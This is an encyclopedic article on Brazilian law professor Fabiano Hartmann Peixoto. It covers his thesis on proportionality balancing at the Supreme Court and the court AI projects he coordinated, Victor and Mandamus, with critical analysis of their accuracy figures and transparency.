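# Fabiano Hartmann Peixoto: law professor and AI researcher at the University of Brasília

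## Legal education, doctorate and career at the University of Brasília

Fabiano Hartmann Peixoto is a law professor at the University of Brasília (UnB), a federal university in Brazil's capital. He studies how courts can use artificial intelligence and leads DR.IA, a UnB research group on the subject. He has worked with Brazilian courts on AI tools since 2018, starting with the Victor project at the Supreme Court. Before working on AI, he studied the theory of legal argument, the field of his doctorate.

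### The courts and the technology

The Supremo Tribunal Federal (STF), Brazil's Supreme Court, decides constitutional questions. Its eleven justices sit as a full court or in two smaller panels. Some questions come from direct challenges to a statute. Others come from individual cases, such as a prisoner's petition for habeas corpus or an extraordinary appeal, in which a losing party brings a constitutional question from a lower court. An extraordinary appeal must also raise a question that matters beyond the parties, a requirement called general repercussion. The court groups such questions into numbered themes. The Conselho Nacional de Justiça (CNJ), a separate council, oversees and regulates the administration of Brazil's courts. In August 2020 it issued Resolution 332, a set of rules on AI in the judiciary.

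In *Direito e Inteligência Artificial*, Hartmann Peixoto (2020) explains machine learning to lawyers as a set of methods for automatically detecting patterns in data and using them to make a projection or take an action. In supervised learning, people first label the examples, and the program learns from the labels. He thinks law suits these methods because it has always generated large amounts of data, most of it unstructured. He also insists that the problem be specific, because learning a sophisticated board game does not enable a program to suggest a medical diagnosis.

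### Degrees and posts

Hartmann Peixoto took his doctorate in law at UnB with a scholarship from CAPES, the federal agency that funds graduate study. He defended his thesis, *A decisão judicial no Supremo Tribunal Federal do Brasil*, on 30 March 2015. His author notes from 2017 and 2020 list neither a first degree nor a master's. By 2017 he was teaching undergraduate and graduate students at UnB as an adjunct professor, a regular faculty rank in Brazil, according to the note in his *Análise da argumentação jurídica em decisão judicial* (2017).

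The longest list of his posts is in the 2020 book, which must date from August or later because it includes a commentary on Resolution 332. At that point he taught in the law faculty, in the graduate law programme, which he also coordinated, and in a professional master's course on law, regulation and public policy. He was also a founding member of the Ibero-American Association of Law and Artificial Intelligence. He had by then completed a postdoctoral stay at FLACSO, the Latin American Faculty of Social Sciences, researching automated decisions in immigration and refugee systems. He gives no dates for the stay, but it must fall between the doctorate and the book.

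He was probably no longer coordinator by 2022. The Universidade de Brasília's *Edital PPGD N° 002/2022* (2022), which invited applications to the graduate programme for 2023, names its issuer as "A Coordenadora", the feminine form of the title. He was one of the editors of the university's law journal in 2023 and 2025.

### Balancing

Claudia Roesler, a scholar of legal argumentation, supervised the thesis. The examining board included Gilmar Mendes, a sitting justice of the STF who had written several of the opinions that Hartmann Peixoto analysed. His place on the board is relevant where the thesis praises those opinions, although its general verdict on the court is unflattering.

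Its subject is balancing, a method for deciding which of two colliding legal principles prevails in a given case. The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy developed it from the case law of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Alexy divides norms into rules, which people either follow or break, and principles, which they can satisfy to varying degrees. A principle, such as freedom or the protection of health, is a command to achieve something as far as the facts and the other norms allow.

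The distinction matters when norms conflict. Trivisonno and Oliveira (2023), in *As condições e a estrutura da ponderação de princípios*, repeat Alexy's example of a school with one rule against leaving the classroom before the bell and another that requires everyone to leave when the fire alarm sounds. The school can write an exception into the first rule. In other conflicts between rules, lawyers declare one of them invalid. When two principles conflict, both remain valid, and the one that yields may prevail in a later case with different facts. Alexy therefore asks judges to state the conditions under which one principle takes precedence. Those conditions then work as a rule for later cases, so the legal consequence of the prevailing principle follows whenever they are present.

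To get there, a judge goes through three steps, which together make up the test of proportionality:

1. Suitability: the measure under review must actually advance one of the principles.
2. Necessity: if two measures advance it equally well, the state must choose the one that does less damage to the other principle.
3. Proportionality in the strict sense: the greater the damage to one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other.

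Balancing proper is the third step. Alexy grades both the damage and the importance as light, moderate or serious and, purely as an illustration, gives the grades the values 1, 2 and 4. In the simplest version of his formula, the weight of the first principle in the case is

W = I ÷ S

where I is the interference with the first principle and S is the importance of satisfying the second. Above 1 the first principle prevails, and below 1 the second does. His own example is a duty to print health warnings on tobacco packets. The duty interferes only lightly with the producers' freedom to carry on their trade, and the medical reasons for it are strong, which gives 1 ÷ 4, so the producers' freedom yields. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, and there Alexy leaves the legislature free to act or not.

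The formula does not determine which grade a judge should assign. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that weighing of this kind has no rational standard and could sacrifice individual rights to collective goals. As Hartmann Peixoto reports it, Alexy does not claim that every case has a single right answer, but he thinks some gradings are plainly untenable, such as calling a total ban on tobacco a light interference and a printed warning a serious one. For the rest, judges have to defend their grades with arguments from statutes, precedents, legal scholarship and facts. Without those arguments, they are only invoking the word "balancing". Hartmann Peixoto asked whether the STF had been applying the method or using the word as something close to an argument from authority.

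### One case: sentence progression for heinous crimes

Brazilian prisoners can ordinarily move from a closed regime to a more open one as they serve their sentences. A 1990 statute required people convicted of "heinous crimes", a legal category of especially grave offences, to serve their whole term in the closed regime. In February 2006 the STF held this requirement unconstitutional in HC 82959, a habeas corpus case brought by one such prisoner.

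Hartmann Peixoto sees a collision in this ruling between legal certainty and the principle that an unconstitutional law is void from the start. The court had earlier upheld the ban, and if it now declared the ban void from 1990 onwards, people could challenge decisions that had long been final. Under his conditions of precedence, nullity prevails where leaving the law's past effects in place would put the structure of constitutional rights and duties at risk, and legal certainty prevails where retroactive nullity threatens chaos. The justices favoured legal certainty, so their ruling applied from then on, to convictions for which progression was still open.

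Most of the balancing is in Mendes's opinion, which is part of a 218-page judgment. Mendes argued that the court could depart from nullity only on a constitutional ground, after "a severe judgment of balancing", and never for reasons of judicial policy. But in the passages that Hartmann Peixoto tabulates, Mendes does not go through suitability and necessity or grade the interference with either principle. Hartmann Peixoto put the case in the group in which balancing is peripheral.

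### Nineteen decisions

Hartmann Peixoto searched the STF's index of rulings on the merits and found 19 decisions, the oldest from 2003. Repeated searches through November 2014 returned the same 19. The search would miss rulings in which justices weighed principles without using the vocabulary of balancing, so the sample covers only explicit balancing.

Judgments of the STF often run past 500 pages, and justices who agree on the result may each give different reasons for it. To compare the judgments, Hartmann Peixoto built a table with eight rows: identification of the case, facts, legal questions, theses, reasons, colliding principles, conditions of precedence, and the choices that produced the outcome. The first five rows come from the Spanish legal philosopher Manuel Atienza, who had adapted the case brief that students write in courses on legal reasoning. Hartmann Peixoto dropped Atienza's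 last two elements and added the last three rows, which cover balancing. A second table compares passages from each judgment with the steps of proportionality and Alexy's rules of argument, such as the rule that whoever wants to set aside a precedent bears the burden of justifying that choice.

He then sorted the decisions by how much work balancing did in them. The collective figures are these:

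| | Balancing central | Balancing peripheral |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 11 | 8 |
| Result of the balancing matched the winning result | 11 | 4 |
| Other justices joined an opinion that used balancing | 5 | 2 |
| A justice changed a vote to join such an opinion | 2 | no figure |
| Justices who took part | 18 | 15 |
| Justices who used balancing or joined an opinion that did | 8 | 6 |

The quality of the reasoning varied widely. Hartmann Peixoto praised HC 104410, a 2012 ruling in which a panel unanimously held that possessing an unloaded gun could be a crime. Mendes, who wrote the leading opinion, weighed public safety against the principle that criminal law should punish only harmful or dangerous conduct, and he took on the burden of departing from earlier rulings. Hartmann Peixoto cites the opinion's fairly short argument in answer to critics who call Alexy's method too cumbersome for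 a working court. He found the reasoning weak in HC 84078, on whether a convicted person can go to prison while appeals are pending, writing that balancing "is mentioned, but not carried out". Only one justice set out to balance, and he stopped at the necessity test because the measure had already failed it.

He concludes that the STF's balancing between 2003 and 2014 had many inconsistencies with the theory behind it, and that, with some exceptions, the justices invoked it as a rhetorical strategy. Balancing also seemed to persuade justices, who changed their votes to follow an opinion based on it in 18% of the decisions. He calls this rhetorical effect not negligible.

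The second claim has weaker support. The 18% is two of the eleven decisions in the central group, and he has no comparison group of judgments without balancing, so the reader cannot tell whether two is a high number. The eleven decisions are also not independent of one another. Four concern the creation or boundaries of municipalities and are so alike that he evaluates them together, three concern firearms, and two concern imprisonment for debt. In the municipal cases, the justice who wrote the lead opinion did revise it after a colleague used balancing to argue for declaring the state law unconstitutional but leaving it in force for 24 months. But the colleague may have persuaded him more by offering a practical solution than by using balancing.

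His evidence for the first claim is the case-by-case tables. He counts votes and alliances but not how many decisions broke each of Alexy's rules, so "many inconsistencies" is one careful reader's judgment. The coding has at least one mistake, apparently a copying error. For the 2007 ruling on Brazil's gun-control statute, the rows for colliding principles and conditions of precedence repeat those of the heinous-crimes case almost word for word, although the gun-control dispute was about public safety, property and pre-trial release.

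### The 2017 model and a harsher verdict on the court

Two years after defending his thesis, Hartmann Peixoto published the eight-row table as a model that other researchers could use. In the article he explains more clearly than in the thesis that by the "quality" of an argument he means fidelity to the theory that a judge claims to follow. A decision can therefore score well and still be wrong or unjust.

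He tries the model on two cases, starting with Lebach, the German dispute that Alexy himself uses to explain balancing. A broadcaster planned a documentary about the killing of four soldiers that would name and picture a man who had been imprisoned for his part in the crime and was about to be released. Freedom to inform normally prevails for current news about a crime, but this news was old and the broadcast endangered the man's return to society, so the court put protection of personality first and barred the programme. The second case is the ruling on the unloaded gun. Both cases were already in the thesis, so the article explains the model more clearly but does not test it further. He leaves open whether a second reader would fill in the rows the same way.

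Trivisonno and Oliveira go further than he does. They argue that the STF does not apply Alexy's theory at all, and that what passes for it in Brazil is a "simulacrum" that makes poorly reasoned decisions look rational. They derive four conditions for balancing in court: the legal system must contain principles in Alexy's sense, judges must have the power to review whether laws are constitutional, they must exercise that power through real deliberation, and there must be a developed body of legal scholarship to guide and criticise them. They find that Brazil easily meets the first two, so the failure must lie in the others. On a court with several members, deliberation means that the justices discuss the reasons they later publish, rather than issuing a disorganised set of reasons from winning and losing votes.

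Hartmann Peixoto had described much the same habit in 2015, when he noted that STF justices may share a result while giving separate and even unique reasons. He treated this as a practical difficulty and dealt with it by searching every opinion in a judgment for traces of balancing. If Trivisonno and Oliveira are right, the habit largely invalidates this approach, because a court whose members do not reason together cannot balance as a court, however good a single opinion may be. They accept that one judge can deliberate alone, in a derivative sense, and apply proportionality in an individual vote. Hartmann Peixoto's favourable reading of the gun case could therefore still hold for Mendes's opinion, but hardly for the STF's collective practice.

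The two works also differ over what the failure means for Alexy's theory. Hartmann Peixoto used the theory as a yardstick and did not set out to confirm or refute it. Trivisonno and Oliveira defend it, arguing that nobody can blame a theory for arbitrary rulings by a court that never applied it. But if a country can have principles and constitutional review and still not meet the conditions for balancing, the theory offers judges there less practical help than its popularity in Brazil suggests.

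## The Victor project at the Supreme Court

Victor is a program that reads extraordinary appeals as they arrive at the STF and suggests which general repercussion theme each one belongs to. The STF and UnB started the project in late 2017, and Hartmann Peixoto became its academic coordinator. It is named after Victor Nunes Leal, a justice from 1960 to 1969 who organised the court's settled case law into short numbered statements.

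### The workload

A constitutional amendment introduced general repercussion in 2004, a filter intended partly to reduce the number of appeals that the STF hears. It also required the court's staff to open each appeal, find the constitutional question in it and compare that question with the court's list of theses, the short statements in which the STF records its answer on a theme. If the appeal matches a theme, the STF sends it back to the lower court, which applies the thesis or waits for the STF to settle one. In an interview with Grespan, Konda and Silva in *A construção da inteligência artificial a serviço do Poder Judiciário brasileiro*, Hartmann Peixoto said that the list had grown from a little over 600 theses when the project began to more than 1,000 by May 2021.

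*Direito na era da inteligência artificial e impactos em direitos fundamentais* (Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat, 2023) reports that about 400 new cases reached the court each working day in 2017, and that just preparing the files for classification occupied about a third of the workforce. *Document classification using a Bi-LSTM to unclog Brazil's supreme court* (Braz, Silva and colleagues, 2018), which Hartmann Peixoto co-wrote, cites the court's own estimate that employees and trainees would need 22,000 hours to analyse the roughly 42,000 cases that arrive in half a year, or about 31 minutes per case. The two case counts are similar, at about 100,000 a year for the first and 84,000 for the second.

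Hartmann Peixoto saw benefits in automation besides speed. He argued that repetitive, tedious work leads to mistakes, rework and occupational illness, and that the court could use the people doing it on harder problems.

### The agreement and the team

The STF's director-general and UnB's rector signed the project agreement in early 2018, and the partners later extended the work through 2020. The law faculty coordinated the project together with the engineering faculty at UnB's Gama campus and the department of computer science. The STF let the university choose the researchers.

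Engineers and computer scientists, including Nilton Silva, Fabricio Braz and Teófilo de Campos, built the models. Hartmann Peixoto led the law team, which prepared the training examples by separating the documents in each case file and identifying each one. He and Roberta Zumblick, another member of the team, also wrote about how the two groups could work together, recommending face-to-face meetings, frequent demonstrations and the short work cycles common in software development. He is listed last among 16 authors on the 2018 paper, which does not list individual contributions. Since his training is in law, the engineers probably deserve most of the credit for the network itself.

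Much of this history comes from Hartmann Peixoto himself. Coelho's master's thesis, *O sistema Victor e a abertura institucional do Supremo Tribunal Federal* (2025), comes from another institution and criticises the court's handling of Victor, but still bases its account of the project's origins on one of his articles and a doctoral thesis he supervised.

The claim that Victor came first also comes from the team. *Projeto Victor*, a 2019 article by Inazawa, Hartmann and colleagues, calls it the first AI project in Brazil's courts and the first at any supreme court in the world, but cites no survey of other courts. Victor may not have been the first in Brazil, because the state court of Rondônia was working on AI at about the same time. That court developed Sinapses, a platform for training and sharing AI models, which the CNJ adapted for national use under a 2018 agreement, according to *Inteligência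 Artificial* (Salomão, Tauk and colleagues, 2023), a Getulio Vargas Foundation study of court systems.

### From scanned file to theme

Before Victor can suggest a theme, it has to turn a case file into usable text. The process has five steps:

1. Text extraction: most documents arrive as scanned images, so a program for optical character recognition (OCR) converts each page into text. If a page already contains digital text, the system checks its quality and uses OCR only where the text is poor.
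2. Separation: about a tenth of the files are single volumes that hold several documents and no index. The system has to find where each document begins and ends.
3. Cleaning and tokens: the system removes scanning errors and stray images, splits the text into tokens (words or other short units) and reduces words with the same root to a common token.
4. Document type: a classifier labels each document as one of the five types that matter most for finding the theme, or as "other".
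5. Theme: a further classifier suggests one or more general repercussion themes for the case. It does not draft any text.

Hartmann Peixoto told Grespan and colleagues that, in the second step, the researchers had not foreseen how many PDFs would arrive without any division into documents. The scans also varied widely, because the STF receives cases from courts with different electronic systems and some scans were made from paper files with stamps, stains and handwriting.

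By 2019 the project's database held about 952,000 documents from some 45,000 cases. To train the model that went into use, the team worked with 22,000 appeals from 2014 to 2017 and selected the 27 most frequent themes, a small part of the court's list. In 2018 the legal news site JOTA estimated that Victor could deal with about 10,000 of the 80,000 extraordinary appeals filed in 2017, so staff would still have had to sort most appeals by hand.

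### The 2018 experiment

The 2018 paper tests only the fourth step, classifying documents by type. Four lawyers labelled 6,814 documents by hand. The team used 70% of them to train a network, 20% to check its settings and 10% for the final test.

The network is a bidirectional LSTM, which processes a text in order while keeping a memory of earlier words. One half works from beginning to end and the other from end to beginning, and the network adds their outputs. A final layer gives a probability for each of the six classes.

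The network reads only the first 1,000 tokens of a document, usually about a page. The first page tends to be the most informative, and later pages in a badly separated file may belong to a different document. The limit also saves time by reducing the number of pages that need OCR, which took about a second per page on one processor core, whereas the network classified a document in about 1.5 milliseconds.

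Braz and colleagues report an F1 score of 84%. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of correct answers among all the documents to which the network gave a certain label. Recall is the share of documents of that type that the network found. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and the result is high only if both are high.

Extraordinary appeals show how this works. The test set contained 63 of them. The network recognised 44, mistook 12 for a related appeal called an agravo, and put the other seven in three other classes. Recall is therefore 44 ÷ 63, or 0.70. The network also gave the label "extraordinary appeal" to 13 documents of other types, so precision is 44 ÷ 57, or 0.77. Together they give an F1 of 0.73, the lowest of the six:

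| Document type | In the test set | Recognised | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial court judgment | 110 | 104 | 0.93 |
| Other documents | 280 | 231 | 0.87 |
| Agravo | 92 | 77 | 0.83 |
| Appellate decision | 82 | 73 | 0.79 |
| Administrative order | 55 | 45 | 0.78 |
| Extraordinary appeal | 63 | 44 | 0.73 |

The paper's sample counts add up to 682, about a tenth of 6,814, and match the rows of the test results, although the paper presents them as counts for the whole dataset. The overall score of 84% gives more weight to larger classes. A plain average of the six scores is about 82%.

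The low score for extraordinary appeals matters because the appeal contains the question that Victor has to match to a theme. But the most common confusion, between these appeals and agravos, may do little harm. A party files an agravo when a lower court refuses to send its extraordinary appeal to the STF, so the two documents often discuss the same question, and a later classifier might find the right theme in either. The experiment does not test this. It also includes no score for the team's earlier network, which depended on hand-written rules to clean the text. The experiment therefore shows that the new network was faster and simpler, but not whether it was more accurate.

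### Later figures for accuracy and speed

Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat give a different result, a mean accuracy (share of correct answers) of 0.911 in August 2019 over 28 classes, probably the 27 themes plus one for everything else. The rise from 84% to 91% does not measure progress, because the task, the classes and the measure had all changed. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat do not give the size of the test set, the results for each class, or whether the mean counts every class equally or gives more weight to the frequent themes, which would make a high score easier to reach.

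They also put Victor's whole cycle at about five seconds, a figure that Salomão and colleagues repeat. At 2018 OCR speeds, one processor core could read about five pages in that time. For longer files, the system would need many cores or would have to skip most of the pages. Neither source describes the hardware or the length of the files. In any case, comparing five seconds with half an hour exaggerates the saving, because it leaves out the time staff spend checking the suggestion.

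### What the court put into use

Sources give different dates for Victor's deployment. On 30 August 2018 the STF announced that its president, Cármen Lúcia, had declared the start of Victor's operation. But in 2019 Inazawa and colleagues still described what they expected of Victor "once in production". The Getulio Vargas Foundation study gives 2020 as the year of deployment. Its researchers generally kept the wording of the courts' own answers, so that date probably comes from the STF. Most likely, an early version ran in 2018 while UnB was still developing the system, and regular use began in 2020.

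By the time of that study, the STF's department for managing precedents was using Victor. But Salomão and colleagues found that nobody could yet measure a significant gain in productivity, because staff reviewed Victor's suggestions in the same way as they analysed appeals without it. This outside finding matters because the project's stated purpose was to free staff for other work. Victor may still classify appeals accurately, since even an accurate tool saves no time if people repeat all its work. Savings do seem possible with other tools. The same study cites figures from the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional matters, showing that six people using a tool called Athos now screen repetitive cases, a job that used to take 32.

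The most detailed recent information comes from written answers that the STF gave Coelho on 11 June 2025. The STF said that Victor was fully deployed and that UnB no longer worked on it. It put Victor's accuracy at around 90% for the themes that currently bring in the most cases. Legal specialists among the users check the results. Victor automatically stops suggesting themes that no longer arrive often.

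The answer on accuracy is close to the 2019 figure but does not independently confirm it, because the STF published neither the test nor the errors. In *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário*, Barroso and Mello (2025) still describe Victor as one of the court's main AI tools. The article's sources run to January 2026. Luís Roberto Barroso is a former president of the STF, so this account also comes from inside the court.

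### Sorting cases and deciding them

Two days after the STF announced the project in May 2018, the newspaper *O Estado de S. Paulo* called Victor "the 12th justice". Hartmann Peixoto rejects the idea. He told Grespan and colleagues that Victor is a thematic classifier and does not influence the justices' decisions, because they have already made the decision when they set the thesis. Like a clerk, Victor only identifies new cases that resemble those the thesis covers.

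This description of the software is fair, but it understates the importance of the classification. Once the court accepts that an appeal belongs to a theme, it can send the appeal back without examining it further, so a party could lose its hearing at the STF because of a wrong match. Victor has little influence on that result, and saves little time, as long as the staff who check its suggestions read every appeal afresh. Its influence and the time saved will both grow if the staff begin to trust the suggestions and read less.

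Hartmann Peixoto accepts that Victor makes mistakes. He said in the interview that because it reproduces patterns in human work, it will also reproduce human errors. He proposed judging it by whether it errs less often than people do and whether its errors create an unacceptable risk. Outsiders cannot apply the first test, because neither the team's published accuracy figures nor the STF's answers include an error rate for the staff.

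Coelho makes a similar complaint about the court. The STF told him that it does not publish reports on Victor's performance because the tool only makes suggestions, which analysts then check. The court stores Victor's outputs, and its senior management can order the code opened for an audit. Coelho replies that human review inside the court does not make the system transparent to outsiders, and he is right that parties cannot challenge errors they have no way of discovering. The public does not know what goes wrong in the remaining 10% of cases, how accurate Victor is on less common themes or which themes the court has switched off.

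Coelho also suggests that an appeal on a theme switched off in Victor might escape the general repercussion filter. This worry is weaker than his others because, by the STF's description, switching off a theme only means that Victor makes no suggestion, and an analyst still has to compare the appeal with the list. He concludes that Victor has brought significant gains in efficiency, although the STF's answers contain no measurement of time saved and he questions whether the gains are real.

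The legal scholar Fausto Santos de Morais raises a more theoretical objection, which Coelho adopts. When a court condenses a judgment into a thesis, it may leave out facts the judgment depended on. A program that efficiently applies the thesis to case after case makes the incomplete version harder to change. Morais calls this "artificial hypernormatization". His example is a ruling that allowed ritual animal sacrifice in religions of African origin. Most justices took into account expert evidence that the animals did not suffer and that worshippers ate the meat, but the thesis mentions neither fact.

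Victor did not create this problem. The justices write the theses, and clerks could apply a badly worded one just as mechanically. Victor was trained on appeals that people had already classified, so it would tend to copy the staff's reading of each theme. The danger is that it would do so more uniformly than a group of clerks, one of whom might notice that a case did not fit. Checking each suggestion against the thesis would not catch the error, because the thesis is incomplete.

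### The tools that followed

The STF has since added three other AI tools, including RAFA 2030 and VitórIA. RAFA 2030, introduced in 2022, classifies cases by the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. The court's own staff built it and trained it on only four of the goals, because the others had too few labelled cases. Its code is open, unlike Victor's. VitórIA, introduced in May 2023, groups similar cases so that the court can identify new disputes that keep recurring. The court can then judge one representative case and return the others to the lower courts.

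MARIA, the court's first tool to use generative AI, goes beyond classification and writes text. Barroso launched it on 16 December 2024 and called it a milestone in the court's modernisation, as Correio da Manhã (2024) reported. Technology companies helped develop it after a public call by the STF. At its launch, it could draft the summaries that head the court's rulings, write reports on appeals and do a first analysis of constitutional complaints, which allege that another authority has disregarded an STF ruling.

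The court also built a function into MARIA that drafts proposed decisions. Barroso chose not to release it while he was president, because he thought the question was not mature enough and the court lacked a rigorous code of ethics for using it. Barroso and Mello still expect AI-drafted decisions to become inevitable.

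## The DR.IA research group and the Mandamus project in Roraima

DR.IA (Direito, Racionalidade e Inteligência Artificial, or Law, Rationality and Artificial Intelligence) is the UnB research group and laboratory through which Hartmann Peixoto studies AI and builds tools with courts. He leads it with Debora Bonat, a UnB law professor who works on civil procedure. Besides Victor, the group's main court project is Mandamus, a system for writing court warrants and assigning them to the officers who deliver them. It developed Mandamus with the state court of Roraima (TJRR), in northern Brazil.

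### The group and its partners

DR.IA belongs to the graduate programme of UnB's law faculty, and the CNPq, Brazil's federal research council, certifies it as a research group. Its members come from law, philosophy and the exact sciences. Hartmann Peixoto writes in his 2020 book that artificial neural networks inspired how the group is organised. Members record the links between projects, reading sessions, courses and events so they can reuse what they learn from one activity in the next.

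He gives no founding date in that description. The group existed by 2019, when its name and logo appeared on a book cover. It may be a year older, because Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat name DR.IA as the law faculty's part of the Victor team, which began work under an agreement from early 2018. But they were writing in 2023 and may have applied a later name to the original team.

Bonat also leads ProLaw-Lab, another CNPq-certified group at UnB, which studies procedure, human rights and especially how Brazilian courts use precedents. She and Hartmann Peixoto say they became convinced through Victor and Mandamus that they should study the technology's benefits and risks alongside human rights, and that this brought the two groups together. In 2020 both groups listed the same five projects (Victor, Mandamus, JuLIA, ConFIA and ADA), so it is hard to credit any of them to one group alone.

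### Books, a journal and courses

The group's book series, published by Alteridade in Curitiba, began with *Inteligência Artificial e Direito* (Hartmann Peixoto and Silva, 2019), an introduction to AI for lawyers. Silva is Roberta Zumblick, Hartmann Peixoto's colleague on the Victor team. The third volume, *Racionalidade no Direito* (Bonat and Hartmann Peixoto, 2020), covers AI and precedents. Hartmann Peixoto wrote the fifth, on ethics and strategy, alone. DR.IA publishes a second series itself and offers it on its website. That series includes a 2020 book by Hartmann Peixoto that condenses parts of the 2019 introduction into entries of a page or less.

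DR.IA also supports the Associação Ibero-americana de Direito e Inteligência Artificial (AID-IA), the non-profit that Hartmann Peixoto helped found. AID-IA's other original supporter was the research group IAJUS. By 2020 the association had representatives in Latin America, Portugal and Spain, and collaborators in Italy and Canada. It publishes a scholarly journal, the *Revista Brasileira de Inteligência Artificial e Direito*, whose first volume in 2020 included Hartmann Peixoto's account of Victor.

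He and Bonat both sit on the editorial board of the Alteridade series, so these publications are a good guide to what the group thinks but not an outside check on its tools. But the board includes at least one critic of how courts use such tools, Fausto Santos de Morais, who made the "hypernormatization" objection to Victor.

The group set up Edu2Tech to prepare courses, videos, tutorials and booklets on AI for law students and practitioners. DR.IA's *The School of Advanced AI Studies (EAJ-IA)* describes a similar programme that is also open to the public and intended partly for judges and court managers. Two of the programme's four postdoctoral projects are about criminal justice, one is about general repercussion and precedents, and one is about technology and the internationalisation of Brazil's courts.

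### The delay in serving warrants

Many judicial decisions have no practical effect until court staff write a warrant (*mandado*) and a court officer delivers it to the person concerned. The warrant may summon a defendant or notify someone of a decision, and need not involve an arrest.

Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat found three problems with this routine: officers never served some warrants, they served others incorrectly, and producing warrants took staff a great deal of work. They call the resulting gaps in a case "dead time." *Development of Artificial Intelligence in the AI-Mandamus Project*, by Corrêa, Bonat and Hartmann Peixoto, traces the project to DR.IA's studies of judicial logistics, the movement of work through a court.

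As evidence of the delay, Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat cite 2010 research with Ipea, a federal economic research institute, on the cost of collecting tax debts through the federal courts. Switching to electronic files had made little difference to the average length of a case. The longest waits were for summonses and personal notices, because nobody could find the debtor or the debtor's property.

This finding supports the view that delivery is a bottleneck, although it comes from other courts and one type of case. It also suggests a limit to what Mandamus can do, because sending the nearest officer to an address does not help if the debtor has moved. TJRR treats the search for people as a separate task. Its digital plan set a 2024 deadline for an app that would look up addresses in several databases, but the court's technology department listed the app as not started in its report on 2023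 and 2024.

### From the judge's decision to the officer's phone

DR.IA's *Mandamus Project*, a page on the group's website, divides the system into a "generation robot", which writes the warrants, and a "distribution robot", which assigns them. Both are software. Together with the accounts from the courts and from Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat, it gives this sequence:

1. Tagging: the team labels past decisions and warrants, which gives the program examples of the warrant that each kind of decision requires.
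2. Generation: when the judge returns a case file to the court's staff, the program reads the decision, identifies whether it requires a warrant and produces the appropriate one.
3. Priority: the warrant goes to a central office, where the second program ranks it by urgency and type. Cases of domestic violence, vulnerable people, defendants in custody and urgent injunctions come first.
4. Assignment: the program uses GPS data from the court's phone app to find the officer closest to the address.
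5. Reordering: the program sorts the queue again every ten minutes, so a new urgent warrant can overtake routine ones.
6. Service: the officer handles the warrant on a smartphone and completes the record there.

The sources differ on the fourth step. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat describe a search for the nearest officer, whereas DR.IA says the program also considers the complexity and nature of the case and tries to balance workloads. A rule based only on distance would give the most work to whichever officers were in busy districts. DR.IA does not say how much weight each criterion has. It presents geolocation as a way to make the officers' work safer and more comfortable, but the same data could let the court follow their movements all day, and DR.IA does not say who can see it.

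A mistake in the second step could also affect people outside the court. If the program chooses the wrong type of warrant, an officer may deliver an order that the judge never gave. Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat write that the system "indicates" the right warrant, which allows for someone to check it. But DR.IA says that AI replaces the adviser's mechanical work of reading the decision and generating the warrant, and does not mention a check before the warrant goes out. In describing their projects, Hartmann Peixoto and Bonat give an accuracy figure for Victor but none for Mandamus. Corrêa and colleagues conclude that legal experts should take part in every stage of development. That may reduce design errors, but it does not show how often the finished program chooses the wrong warrant.

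### Use in Roraima and other courts

On 6 and 7 January 2021, the presidents of TJRR and the CNJ signed an agreement to make Mandamus a module of the PDPJ-Br, a national platform on which courts develop and share software. Under the CNJ's *Termo de Cooperação Técnica nº 001/2021* (2021), TJRR would keep a team working on the module and the CNJ would provide technical infrastructure if necessary. Neither partner paid the other. The agreement ran for two years, and the partners could extend it to five, until January 2026.

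The two courts' bodies also said they wanted the system to shorten the average time for each case and lower the congestion rate, the share of cases that remain pending. They expected automatic warrants to do both.

TJRR has since published figures on how many warrants officers serve through Mandamus and how many through Projudi, the court's general case-management system:

| | 2023 | January to September 2024 |
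|---|---|---|
| Warrants distributed | 97,876 | 89,124 |
| Warrants served | 96,979 | 86,648 |
| Served through Mandamus | 24,241 | 42,201 |
| Served through Projudi | 72,743 | 44,469 |

The share of warrants served through Mandamus rose from 25% to 49%, and the monthly average rose from about 2,000 warrants to about 4,700. The last two rows add up to more than the total served, by 5 warrants in 2023 and 22 in 2024, but these differences are too small to affect the trend.

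Mandamus is therefore in regular use, but the figures do not show that it made the court faster. TJRR does not compare how long a warrant takes in Mandamus and in Projudi, and it gives neither of the two measures in the 2021 agreement for cases handled with Mandamus. The share of warrants served is also weak evidence. It was already 99% in 2023, when three quarters of warrants went through Projudi, and the 97% for 2024 probably reflects warrants that officers still had in hand at the end of September. The figures also do not separate warrants that the generation program wrote from those that staff wrote and Mandamus only distributed.

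In the same report, TJRR estimates that another set of programs, which perform routine clerical steps in three court units, saved staff 454,829 mouse clicks. Comparing delivery times for Mandamus and Projudi would be more informative, and the court should already have the dates it needs. A fair comparison would have to account for the type of warrant and the district, because urgent cases and short journeys would reduce delivery times under either system.

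DR.IA gives a much larger figure, saying that the system could "hypothetically" cut the time to execute a warrant from 90 days to a few minutes. The program could well write and assign a warrant in minutes, but an officer still has to travel to the address and find the person there. The estimate is plausible only if the address is correct, an officer is free nearby and someone is home. Those conditions are easier to meet in a city, and the court uses Mandamus in the judicial district of Boa Vista, the state capital. The CNJ helped supply ten phones for the officers there. Elsewhere in the state, TJRR has had to install satellite links to bring some of its remote service posts online.

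By the time of the report, the state courts of Pará and Mato Grosso were also using the system. The state courts of Amapá and Maranhão and the federal appeals court for the 1st Region were validating it, and the state courts of Bahia, Amazonas and Paraná were in preliminary talks. This is better evidence of the system's usefulness than DR.IA's estimate, since these courts have no obvious stake in the group's reputation. But a court may adopt a tool because a national platform makes it easy to obtain, before anyone has measured its benefits.

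It is unclear how much of the current software comes from UnB. Hartmann Peixoto is the project's academic coordinator, and Corrêa and colleagues say Mandamus resulted from a collaboration between UnB and TJRR. The 2021 agreement does not mention the university, and it reserves the rights in the development materials to TJRR, for the CNJ's use. TJRR says simply that it developed Mandamus. These accounts could all be true if the researchers designed and trained the first models while the court built the app, connected it to Projudi and kept improving it. In that case, the court's staff deserve much of the credit for the system's growth since 2023.

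### JuLIA, ConFIA, ADA and other proposals

JuLIA extends the logistics studies behind Mandamus from warrants to the whole course of a case. The researchers plan to use the CNJ's DataJud statistics to map how cases move through a court, and then suggest where AI could help. JuLIA is a research project, unrelated to the tools with similar names at other Brazilian courts. DR.IA describes JuLIA's methods but no finished program, and the benefits it lists under JuLIA's aims are Victor's.

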